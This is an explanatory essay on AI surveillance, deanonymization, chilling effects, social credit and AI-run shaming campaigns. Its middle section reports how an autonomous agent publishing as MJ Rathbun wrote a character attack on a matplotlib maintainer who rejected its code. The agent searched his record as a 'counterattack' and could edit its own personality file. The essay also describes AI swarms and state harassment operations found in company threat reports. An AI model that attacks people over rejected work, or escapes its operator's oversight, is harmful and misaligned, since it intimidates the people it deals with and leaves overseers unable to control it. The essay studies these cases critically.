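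State media rarely mention repression when they cover social credit. Xu and colleagues examined 646 reports on the system from three major outlets and found a negative tone in 2.8 per cent. Only one sentence, in one article, discussed possible political repression. Such coverage helps keep approval high, but it limits how many people the system can frighten. A penalty deters someone only if she thinks she might suffer it, so a resident who has never heard of her city's scoring scheme won't censor herself because of it.

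### How little of it concerns opinions

Opinions are not grounds for being put on the national court blacklist. A court could list someone for refusing to obey a judgment in a case about something they said, but the punishment would still be for the refusal.

Some local schemes punish political acts. Meritown has 71 "severe" offences that immediately lower a resident's level, and political behaviour accounts for a quarter of them, more than any other category. Two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the authorities over a grievance, which is legal but which local officials often discourage. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters, according to SCCEI's summary of Xu and colleagues' work. Another SCCEI summary, *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, says that records often cover protesting and spreading unsanctioned information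 online.

These rules could well silence people, but no study described here measured whether they do. The experiments measured repayment, spending and support for the system. To measure an effect on speech, researchers could compare how many petitions or critical posts people write in similar cities before and after one of them adopts such a rule.

The closest evidence of social stigma comes from the nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users that Xu and colleagues analysed. In it, 62 per cent said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to keep a positive attitude towards them. That would make the score a label in Link and Phelan's sense, which people use to decide whom to avoid. But the question was hypothetical, and many people would probably forgive a friend they had known for years.

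MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* notes that domestic security platforms more invasive than social credit had advanced rapidly and with far fewer limits. Social credit may therefore cause little of the fear of speaking in China, such as the fear of protesting that appeared in the list experiments.

### Chinese rules since 2025

The guidelines of March 2025 contain 23 measures. The rules that followed have extended blacklists to new areas and given people clearer ways off them. In July 2026, the national financial regulator issued its first general rules for a blacklist, effective 1 October. The blacklist covers serious misconduct such as obtaining loans by fraud. According to *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台* (Ni, 2026), the regulator must warn people before listing them and let them argue their case, and people who meet three conditions can apply for early removal after a year.

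"Credit repair", the official term for clearing a record, has become a large part of the system. Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026) reports 2.34 million new entries on the court blacklist in 2025 and 2.67 million removals through credit repair. The newspaper says that courts now try harder to separate people who won't pay from people who can't, and that repair only changes a record from "unrepaired" to "repaired" and never erases the past. National measures in force since 1 April 2026 go further for companies by barring credit platforms from sharing or using a negative record after its removal, according to the law firm CMS.

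The statistics bureau's revised rules, effective 1 December 2026, increase public exposure for companies that seriously falsify statistics but reduce it for the people who run them. The companies stay on public display for one to three years, instead of one, and must wait a year rather than six months to apply for credit repair. Jiang (2026), in *统计严重失信企业信用管理办法新修*, reports that the rules no longer provide for publishing the personal details of the people who run these companies, which makes them less likely to be shamed in their own communities.

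In April 2026, the government also announced a common framework for evaluating companies' credit, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). This is the closest recent step towards unified scoring, and it applies to businesses.

### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act and some AI companies' own rules ban some social scoring. The Act's ban, in Article 5, has applied to both governments and private companies since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, breaking it can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay other parts of the Act, mainly its duties for high-risk systems, but leave this ban in place.

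The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. It would not normally cover a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant missed earlier repayments. It probably would cover a city that used AI to score people's conduct on buses and then denied them housing because of their scores.

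Much of what people associate with Chinese social credit might fall outside the ban. The act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so the ban could exclude a points table like Changde's. A scheme that offers only rewards would also be harder to challenge, because the ban concerns bad treatment. Chen and Grossklags mention one such scheme, an app that the Italian city of Bologna introduced in 2022 to reward citizens for "virtuous behavior".

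The ban would offer Ruth, the campaigner for the homeless shelter, some protection. If a letting agency used AI to score tenants on years of their political posts and turned her away because of her score, it would probably be breaking the law. But if her neighbour used AI to find a single post and send it to her employer, the AI would not have scored her over time, and she would have to turn to other laws, such as those on privacy or harassment.

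## AI monitoring and self-censorship

Ruth's neighbour has to find her post before he can send it to her employer. People who say unpopular things online or in an office chat have mostly relied on hardly anyone looking. A large company's staff might send 100,000 messages a day, and someone who reads 500 a day will see only one in 200 of them.

Keyword searches can check more messages than human readers can, but they are bad at identifying opinions. If the head of the analyst's department searches the office chat for the word "failing", he will find a loyal colleague's message that anyone who calls the product failing is wrong, but miss the analyst's message that she was glad she owned no shares in the company.

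A language model can read all 100,000 messages and judge what each one means. It can also connect remarks a person made months apart that revealed little on their own. This costs little. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $27 per 1,000 documents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to judge whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The documents averaged about 750 words, far longer than most chat messages. Under the earlier detection calculation, being noticed more often can silence a speaker even if the penalty stays the same.

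### How often AI can name an anonymous author

Pseudonyms protect writers less than they used to. Desai and colleagues gave AI models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of possible authors. The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author.

| Texts | Correctly attributed |
|---|---|
| Peer reviews in Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| Comments by very active Reddit users | 69% |
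| About 15,000 reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, never made public | 55% |
| Research papers (naming any one of the authors) | 46% |

On Reddit, the model named a username, which does not by itself reveal who the person is, and the 69 per cent figure applies only to people with more than 500 posts in the past year. Success depended on how much of an author's writing the model had probably seen in training. For 91 stories by unknown writers, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named no authors correctly, and it named fewer than 2 per cent of authors it had rated completely unfamiliar. The analyst, who has published nothing, would therefore be hard to identify this way, while a well-known columnist writing anonymously would be at much greater risk.

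AI agents that can search the web can identify anonymous authors without prior knowledge of them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agents named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

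Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link an account to their CV have little reason to hide their identity. The agents identified between 25 and 52 per cent of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. Accounts are also somewhat harder to match when there are more candidates. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 68 per cent among 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent among 89,000, with one match in ten wrong in both cases.

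A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but would have needed hours for each person. Few people would pay for that much work to punish a rude remark about a product, but many more might if it cost $4.

### What people do when they think someone is watching

A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear that someone is watching or may punish them. To look for one, Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly views of certain Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance in June 2013. The articles covered 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban". Views fell by almost 30 per cent after the leaks.

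News events such as the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have led more people to read about terrorism shortly before the leaks, which would exaggerate the later fall. But Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that views fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, which news events would not easily explain. Much of the surveillance had been going on for years before June 2013, so readers were presumably reacting to the news of it.

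Other research after the leaks gave mixed results. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), found that Google searches fell most for terms that were personally embarrassing and might also cause trouble with the government. But Preibusch, in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), found that people's privacy habits had hardly changed. People may avoid a few risky subjects without doing more to protect their privacy in general.

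Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment tested speech rather than reading. She showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to give their opinion. Some had first been reminded that the government monitors what people do online. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that the results depended on what participants thought of surveillance. After the reminder, those who supported surveillance were more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were outnumbered. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The pattern did not appear among those who rejected surveillance, so reminding people of surveillance does not silence everyone in the minority.

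Stoycheff measured whether people said they would stay silent, while Penney measured what people did. Intended silence is easier to study because a researcher can randomly choose who receives the reminder, but it has the same weakness as Noelle-Neumann's train question. Actual silence is harder to detect in speech than in reading, because Wikipedia counts its page views but nobody can count the posts people decided not to write. Researchers have to infer them from a fall in the total, which could also mean that people lost interest or took the conversation elsewhere.

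Neither study told participants that an AI was watching, but Schlund and Zitek did in the four experiments of *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). People monitored by an algorithm generally felt less free than those monitored by a human. They also did worse at tasks that involved coming up with ideas, and complained more about the surveillance. The results suggest that AI monitoring can cause resentment. They don't show whether resentful people would stay silent when complaining is dangerous, because these participants had nothing to lose by complaining and the experiments did not test whether they would hide an unpopular opinion.

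### Fear of the law and fear of other people

Lawyers have traditionally attributed chilling effects to fear of the law. If a rule is vague, people avoid anything it might forbid. Penney argued in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that this explanation is too narrow. In his view, people who are unsure how to behave, and who think others may be watching, look for what is normal and do that. Surveillance therefore makes people conform, which affects what they say as well as what they leave out.

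Stoycheff's results support him, because people who thought they were in the majority became more willing to speak under surveillance, and fear of the law would not make anyone speak more. Marthews and Tucker's results also suggest that embarrassment matters as well as fear of the government.

But the conformity theory makes the wrong prediction when the watcher disagrees with the people around the speaker. A foreign student in the United States whose friends all oppose the war in Gaza would join them at a protest if she wanted to conform. If she stays home because the government might cancel her visa, she is breaking her friends' norms out of fear of the law. Penney could reply that she is conforming to what officials consider normal, but then "norm" would cover anything a powerful watcher wants, and it would be hard to think of evidence against the theory. It is more useful to treat fear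 of the law and conformity as separate causes that often occur together, since a court ruling might relieve the student's fear of deportation but wouldn't help someone who was afraid of her friends.

### Foreign students in the United States

In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the State Department was launching an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the government considers terrorist. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*, AI would review students' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas after its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

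Much of what is known about how officials chose people comes from a trial in Boston in July 2025. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association had sued over what they called a policy of ideological deportation. Peter Hatch, a senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that the agency had formed a "Tiger Team" to investigate student protesters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark trial ends with court's ruling to come* reports that the team relied mainly on lists from Canary Mission, a private website that publishes the names of people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025) says the site has more than 5,000 names.

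Analysts wrote reports on some of these people and passed them to another ICE official, Andre Watson, who referred cases to the State Department. Watson said he had never declined to refer a case, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio daily trial updates*. Another official conceded that the memo recommending action against Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student, had highlighted an opinion article she co-wrote.

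The government described the process differently. Hatch said investigators dropped most leads when they found no link to protests, and that the procedure had existed since at least 2019, according to First Amendment Watch. A government lawyer told the court that the revocations were a response to national security threats and did not discriminate by viewpoint.

| Part of the programme | Where the information comes from |
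|---|---|
| The name "Catch and Revoke" | A State Department cable among the trial exhibits |
| Choosing people from Canary Mission's lists | Sworn testimony by an ICE official |
| Considering what students had said or written | Sworn testimony by an official |
| Using AI to read students' posts | Axios's report and allegations in a separate lawsuit |

The confirmed part of the programme therefore needed little or no AI. A private group had already found and publicised people whose views it condemned, and the government added a much heavier punishment. If the government also used AI to read students' accounts, it could have found people nobody had denounced.

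Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the administration had unconstitutionally chilled the speech of noncitizens. A later order set the policy aside and also protects noncitizens who belonged to either association during the case. If the government worsens their immigration status and they challenge the change, courts must presume it was retaliation for their speech unless the government proves otherwise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The government has appealed, and filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026.

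In a second case, brought by Stanford University's student newspaper, Judge Noël Wise ruled on 28 August 2026 that the government was unconstitutionally silencing critics of Israel's war in Gaza and others. The newspaper said some international students had been afraid to speak out, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*. The government appealed that ruling too, and Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal* reports that the appeals court agreed to hear it faster than usual. In a case about social media checks on visa applicants, however, Judge J. Michelle Childs found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue on free speech grounds, according to Inside Higher Ed.

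The lawsuit that deals most directly with AI is still at an early stage, and its claims have not yet been proven. Three labour unions filed it in New York in October 2025. In EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), they allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, but Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, reports in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* that it is going ahead.

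It is also unclear how many people have stopped speaking out. The State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, according to AIP, but that figure covers all reasons, many of them unrelated to speech. One witness at the trial had cancelled a trip to Germany to see his dying brother because he feared he might suffer the same fate as the students, according to Law360's *American Association of University Professors et al v. Rubio et al*. Such testimony comes from people who support the lawsuit, and it cannot show how common their fear is. But students who read the Axios report had a reason to be careful whether or not any AI looked at their posts.

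### Iran's cameras and reporting app

Iran requires women to wear a headscarf, and many have gone without one as a public protest. In March 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported on how the government finds these women. Its investigators obtained a copy of Nazer, an Iranian police app that lets approved members of the public report women without a headscarf in cars, taxis, buses, metro carriages and ambulances.

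The app's users can enter the place, the time and the vehicle's number plate. According to the Associated Press story on AccessWDUN (2025), the app then alerts the police and texts a warning to the vehicle's owner, who may lose the vehicle for ignoring the warnings. A taxi driver who receives one has a reason to tell his next passenger to cover her hair, even if he disagrees with the law. The warnings therefore work much like Axelrod's metanorms, which are norms of punishing people who don't punish violations.

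The investigators also reported that the authorities used drones to watch women in public places and had installed facial recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran to find women without a headscarf. They believed, with less certainty, that cameras on major roads were being used for the same purpose. Iran's mission to the UN did not immediately comment, according to The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*.

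Facial recognition is AI, but the app mostly depends on people. According to UN Geneva's *HRC Press Conference* (2025), a member of the mission said users had to pass vetting before they could file complaints. Vetting probably reduces false reports and makes it harder for opponents to flood the police with them. These findings describe the situation in early 2025 and do not show how many women started wearing a headscarf because of the technology, since other penalties and the killing of protesters also gave them reasons to be afraid.

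### Where monitoring fails

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it scans millions of posts. Suppose a university has 20,000 students with 500 posts each, and 100 of the students have voiced a forbidden view. The software finds all 100, but it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless posts. Across about 10 million posts, that produces around 1,000 false alarms. About 5 per cent of the students who never voiced the view will have at least one post flagged, and they will outnumber the real dissenters by almost ten to one.

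Mistakenly punishing people who stay silent can weaken enforcement. Suppose speaking is worth 10 to a student, the penalty is 100, and the chance of punishment if she speaks is 15 per cent. If silence is safe, her expected loss from speaking is 15, so she stays silent. But if she faces a 7 per cent chance of punishment even when she says nothing, speaking adds only 8 percentage points to her risk. Her extra expected loss is then 8, which is less than speaking is worth to her, so she speaks.

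That holds only if the mistakes affect people at random. Software is more likely to misjudge students who quote the forbidden view, joke about it or argue against it. Students can avoid such mistakes by never mentioning the subject. The software then silences discussion well beyond the view its operator wanted to suppress, including arguments that support the operator's side.

The Wikipedia study suggests that secret monitoring deters nobody until people learn of it. It can still help an enforcer punish people, and others may become more careful about what they say once they hear of the punishments. An enforcer who mainly wants silence may do better to announce a barely working system than to keep an effective one secret.

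People who do know about monitoring can move their conversations elsewhere. If the analyst thinks that software reads the office chat, she can talk to a friend over lunch. A researcher who counted critical messages would record a chilling effect, even though the analyst and her friend were still discussing the figures. If all seven doubters met for lunch, they might discover that they were the majority. But colleagues who were not invited would see only praise in the office chat, and would have more reason than before to think that nobody had doubts.

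Private conversations are also unsafe if someone in them might report what was said. For example, an employer who cannot listen to staff conversations at lunch can still reward staff for reporting them.

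## Shaming campaigns run by AI

Once an employer has identified a critic, AI can also write the accusation meant to disgrace him. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month.

He described the case in four blog posts, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers and leave them to work online with little supervision.

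### An attack on a volunteer

Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling with a flood of poor AI-written contributions, and they required new code to have a human behind it who could show they understood it. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, even though writing it up took him longer than making the change himself would have.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February 2026, evening | The agent begins a 59-hour stretch of activity on GitHub, the website where volunteers manage matplotlib's code. |
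| By Wednesday 11 February | It proposes a change to matplotlib, and Shambaugh closes the request. Eight hours into the stretch, it publishes an attack of about 1,100 words. |
| Thursday 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first account. The agent has already posted an apology. |
| Friday 13 February, morning | The stretch of activity ends. |
| About 17 February | The agent's operator comes forward anonymously. |

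In the post attacking Shambaugh, the agent claimed that he had lashed out because he felt threatened by a capable AI, and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". It called his decision prejudice and discrimination. The agent then commented under the closed request, linking to the post and writing "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib". Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the comment on his blog.

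A second post by the agent, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), describes how it prepared the attack. It searched Shambaugh's GitHub record and found at least seven speed improvements of his that matplotlib had accepted. One made the code 25 per cent faster. The agent measured its own change at 36 per cent and presented the difference in treatment as hypocrisy. The post lists this under the heading "Counterattack" and includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

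### Which parts were false

Shambaugh wrote that the attack presented hallucinated details as fact, but he didn't list them. His posts do let readers check the attack's main claims.

| Claim in the attack | How accurate it was |
|---|---|
| He closed the request because an AI had made it | True, but the attack left out the project's rule and the reason for reserving the task |
| He had contributed the same kind of code himself | Apparently true |
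| He acted out of insecurity and fear of competition | A guess about his motives, stated as fact |
| He was prejudiced | A label, which readers could accept or reject according to what they think AI agents are owed |

The guess about Shambaugh's motives worked by giving readers a false or at least unfounded belief about him. The rest of the attack could have put pressure on him without any falsehood and without changing his opinion of the code. An accurate post that named him, set out his record and called him prejudiced would still have turned up whenever someone searched for his name. The attack also made an ordinary argument, that maintainers should judge code on its merits, which readers could accept without thinking any worse of him.

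He was enforcing a rule rather than voicing an unpopular opinion, but the pressure works the same way, and it also affects other maintainers. A volunteer gains very little from rejecting any one request, so if doing so carries even a small risk of a personal attack, some volunteers may accept the code or stop reviewing it.

Shambaugh did not give in. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either. In his first post, which the AI Incident Database has copied in full, Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual as it was" but thought it would work against the right person. In his second, he called it effective because about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Both can be true, since the attack failed to sway him but won over some onlookers, mostly people who had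 followed a link straight to the agent's post without reading his account or the GitHub discussion. The figure is Shambaugh's impression of the comments he came across, and some of those commenters may simply have thought that good code deserves a review.

The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. It withdrew the story and admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and the reporter apologised. In a third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh treated this as an example of how reputation holds people accountable. Readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame. The agent had no comparable reputation to lose, and nobody yet knew who ran it. An enforcer in that position has little reason to fear retaliation, one of the main risks of punishing people.

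### Who directed it

The operator said they set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They used several models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. By their account, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported that people disliked its post, the operator told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for six more days.

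Their statement is garbled on the most important point. They wrote that they did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh and did not read the post before it appeared. They also wrote, between these two denials, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not".

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared. In the fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh remarked on how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get round a model's safeguards.

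He gave his own odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions to do so | 75% | It was active day and night at regular intervals, and produced long posts faster than a person could | The operator could send it messages at any time, and has not released a log of them |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could have made up the whole account | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll |
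| A person pretended to be an AI | 5% | One study estimated that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | The posts read like AI text, and the operator's own writing does not |

The activity data are strong evidence against the last explanation but do much less to separate the first two, because an operator can still send a one-line order in the eighth hour of a 59-hour run. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well act this way unprompted, and also that an operator could very easily tell it to. Without the message log, the 75 per cent estimate is only a reasonable guess.

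Shambaugh argued that whether an operator ordered the attack or the agent launched it unprompted matters less than people think, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the next target, but the distinction matters more for anyone choosing a remedy. If operators order such attacks, the authorities have to be able to find them. If agents launch them unprompted, operators who mean no harm also need software that requires approval before it publishes anything about a named person.

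The case may still be unusual. Nine months later, in November 2026, Matias (2026) cited it while looking for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He expected deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

### One operator with many voices

Rathbun was one agent posting under one name, so readers could see that the criticism of Shambaugh came from a single account. An operator who controls many accounts could create *synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of wide agreement.

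In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues (2026) warn about swarms of AI personas that work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each persona keeps a lasting identity and memory, sounds different from the others, and adjusts to the replies it gets. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to recognise because they mostly repeated the same message.

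The article describes two ways a swarm could change what people say. Its personas could spread a view through many separate communities and approve of each other's posts, so that people in each community think most others hold it. They could also abuse a politician, journalist or dissident, with each persona responding to what the target says. The target would seem to face thousands of angry strangers and might leave public life before anyone realized the anger was artificial.

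Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways to harm "conditional claims that may materialize". Their evidence concerns earlier or simpler operations.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. | Documented |
| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. | Documented |
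| A pro-Kremlin network publishes articles meant mainly for the programs that gather training data for AI. | The network is documented, but its purpose is an inference from its design and its few human readers |
| One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to people's replies. | Projection |
| People would take the personas for a real majority and adjust their opinions to it. | Projection |
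| Artificial abuse would drive its targets out of public life. | Projection |

The Russian result is a reason not to assume that fake accounts work. But the study measured opinions and voting, not whether abuse frightened anyone into silence.

A fake crowd misleads people because they count its members as independent. Suppose Ruth wants a homeless shelter on her street and starts with even odds that most of the street opposes it. Each independent objection from a neighbour doubles those odds, so five raise them to 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. If one man wrote all five, they should count as a single objection, which makes the odds 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Ruth can't make this correction unless she knows that one man wrote them.

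Schroeder and colleagues point out that once people know AI-run crowds exist, someone can discredit a genuine critic by calling him a bot. Some operators might welcome exposure, because confusion about who is real would help them nearly as much as a successful campaign.

The remedies can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Requiring real names would stop many fake accounts, but it would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove that they are human and then post anonymously. They also want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging what posts say, so nobody has to decide what is true. But a real protest movement can look coordinated too, since its members often start posting about the same thing on the same day.

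### How few accounts it might take

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Björn Ross and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to estimate how many fake accounts it would take to start a spiral of silence. The simulated people spoke up or fell silent depending on the opinions they saw. In a highly polarised network, bots making up only 2 to 4 per cent of participants could be enough to tip the apparent climate of opinion their way in two out of three cases. The result depended on how densely the network was connected and on the bots' positions in it.

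Suppose 30 fake accounts post in support of the bypass in the town of 1,000 people, who are evenly split over it. If 500 residents post, half on each side, readers see 280 supporters and 250 opponents, or 53 per cent support. If only 100 residents post, again split evenly, readers see 80 supporters and 50 opponents, or 62 per cent support. The fake accounts keep posting when residents stop out of fatigue or fear, so they make up a growing share of the people who seem to be posting.

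Winning two times in three is a real advantage but far from control, since two evenly matched sides should each win about half the time without bots. The simulation also assumes that people react to the climate of opinion, and in surveys that reaction is weak on average. Later simulations with language models, such as the film ratings and the town hall meeting, let agents converge or fall silent but did not test how many fake accounts it would take to silence real people.

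### Rebukes from fake accounts

For his experiment in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), Kevin Munger found 242 white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur against other users. He used fake accounts to send each man in the treatment groups one public reply, reminding him that such language hurts real people. The accounts appeared to belong to either a white man or a black man, and had either very few followers or about 500.

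Only the rebuke from the apparently white man with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. Men who gave some personal information on their profiles used the slur more after a rebuke from the apparently black man with few followers. Every rebuke had the same wording, so the difference came from who seemed to be disapproving. This fits the idea that sanctions hurt most when they come from people whose good opinion the target wants.

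Munger wrote the message himself and used no AI. His subjects had no reason to doubt that a person had written to them, so the experiment shows how disapproval can affect people who are mistaken about its source. It also shows that social pressure can protect people from abuse.

In a later field experiment, *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel studied 2,664 users who had posted hateful content on X (formerly Twitter). Some users received a standard message, and others received a reply that a language model had written to fit their post. The messages either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of misbehaving online. The standard warning reduced hateful posting, but the tailored replies did not and may have made matters worse.

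That result is some evidence against the theory that AI will make shaming more powerful by tailoring it to each target. The tailored replies may have read like lectures or invited arguments, and a newer model might write better ones. But the message that worked did so by mentioning consequences, and someone could have sent it without AI.

### Campaigns that AI companies have found

States have long harassed their critics, and AI companies can now see some of the people who do it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics.

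In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user came back with a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI searched the internet for signs that the operations in the reports had really happened.

| What the user reported | What OpenAI found |
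|---|---|
| Operators had spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead. | Fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone had circulated in August 2023. |
| A website had published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. | A site with the same unusual name existed, and OpenAI had linked it to a Chinese operation in 2024. |
| Complaints against the dissident Hui Bo had led X to restrict his account. | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm why. |
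| Officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, or put up posters in the suspect's home town. | This would have happened offline, where OpenAI could not check it. |
| Operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about his or her public statements. | OpenAI could not check this either. |

Together, these methods cover most of what Ruth's neighbour could have done to keep her away from the council meeting. The obituaries were false, but the website would have put pressure on the dissidents even if everything on it had been accurate. A false accusation to an employer deceives the employer to put pressure on the employee.

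The work needed many people. One report counted 300 operators in the user's province, and other updates mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The user also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the posts it found did not seem to come from its own models. It would be fair to call the campaign human harassment with some help from AI. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which takes the side of the targeted dissidents, goes further and says the report confirms that the Communist Party has been using AI to carry out cyberattacks and online harassment. OpenAI has good evidence of the harassment but much weaker evidence of what AI contributed to it.

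Most of the posts reached almost nobody. According to the user, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found videos about Takaichi that four or fewer people had watched.

Reach is a good measure of propaganda but a poor one of intimidation, because a threat only has to reach its target. According to the user's reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether. People reporting to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, and several of the named targets were still posting at the end of November 2025. OpenAI nevertheless thought the claims should be taken seriously because of the harassment that accompanied them. Any dissidents who did give up would also be the hardest to find and ask about it.

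Other cases come closer to synthetic consensus. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, a radio station, it describes nine cases in which groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then used them to push the same political view over a week. The groups were based in Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using its models for surveillance. Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* reports that the Iranian targets included ethnic minorities and dissidents.

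Private firms sell similar services. AI News' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* describes an "influence-as-a-service" business from Anthropic's March 2025 report. The business used Claude to write posts and make tactical decisions for more than 100 fake accounts. Of these cases, it most resembles the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues predict, though those swarms would have thousands of accounts.

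Fake crowds can also reward people for saying what an operator wants. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fake American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. In Kuran's terms, this raises the reputational payoff of one view instead of lowering the payoff of another. The influencer might reasonably have concluded that the criticism was popular. The accounts belonged to one of two clusters, both probably from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* says both clusters were trying to manipulate a legitimate debate about technology. One of them blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, a complaint many real Americans share. An operator who joins a real crowd is harder to detect than one who invents a crowd, and exposing the operator may unfairly discredit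 the real people in it.

Many operations that use AI have little to do with shaming anybody. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread Russian and Iranian messages about world affairs. Threat reports are also a poor guide to how common any of these operations are. Each company sees only its own users, and an operator who runs an open model on his own computer appears in no report unless he makes a mistake, as did the officer who wanted better prose for his progress reports.

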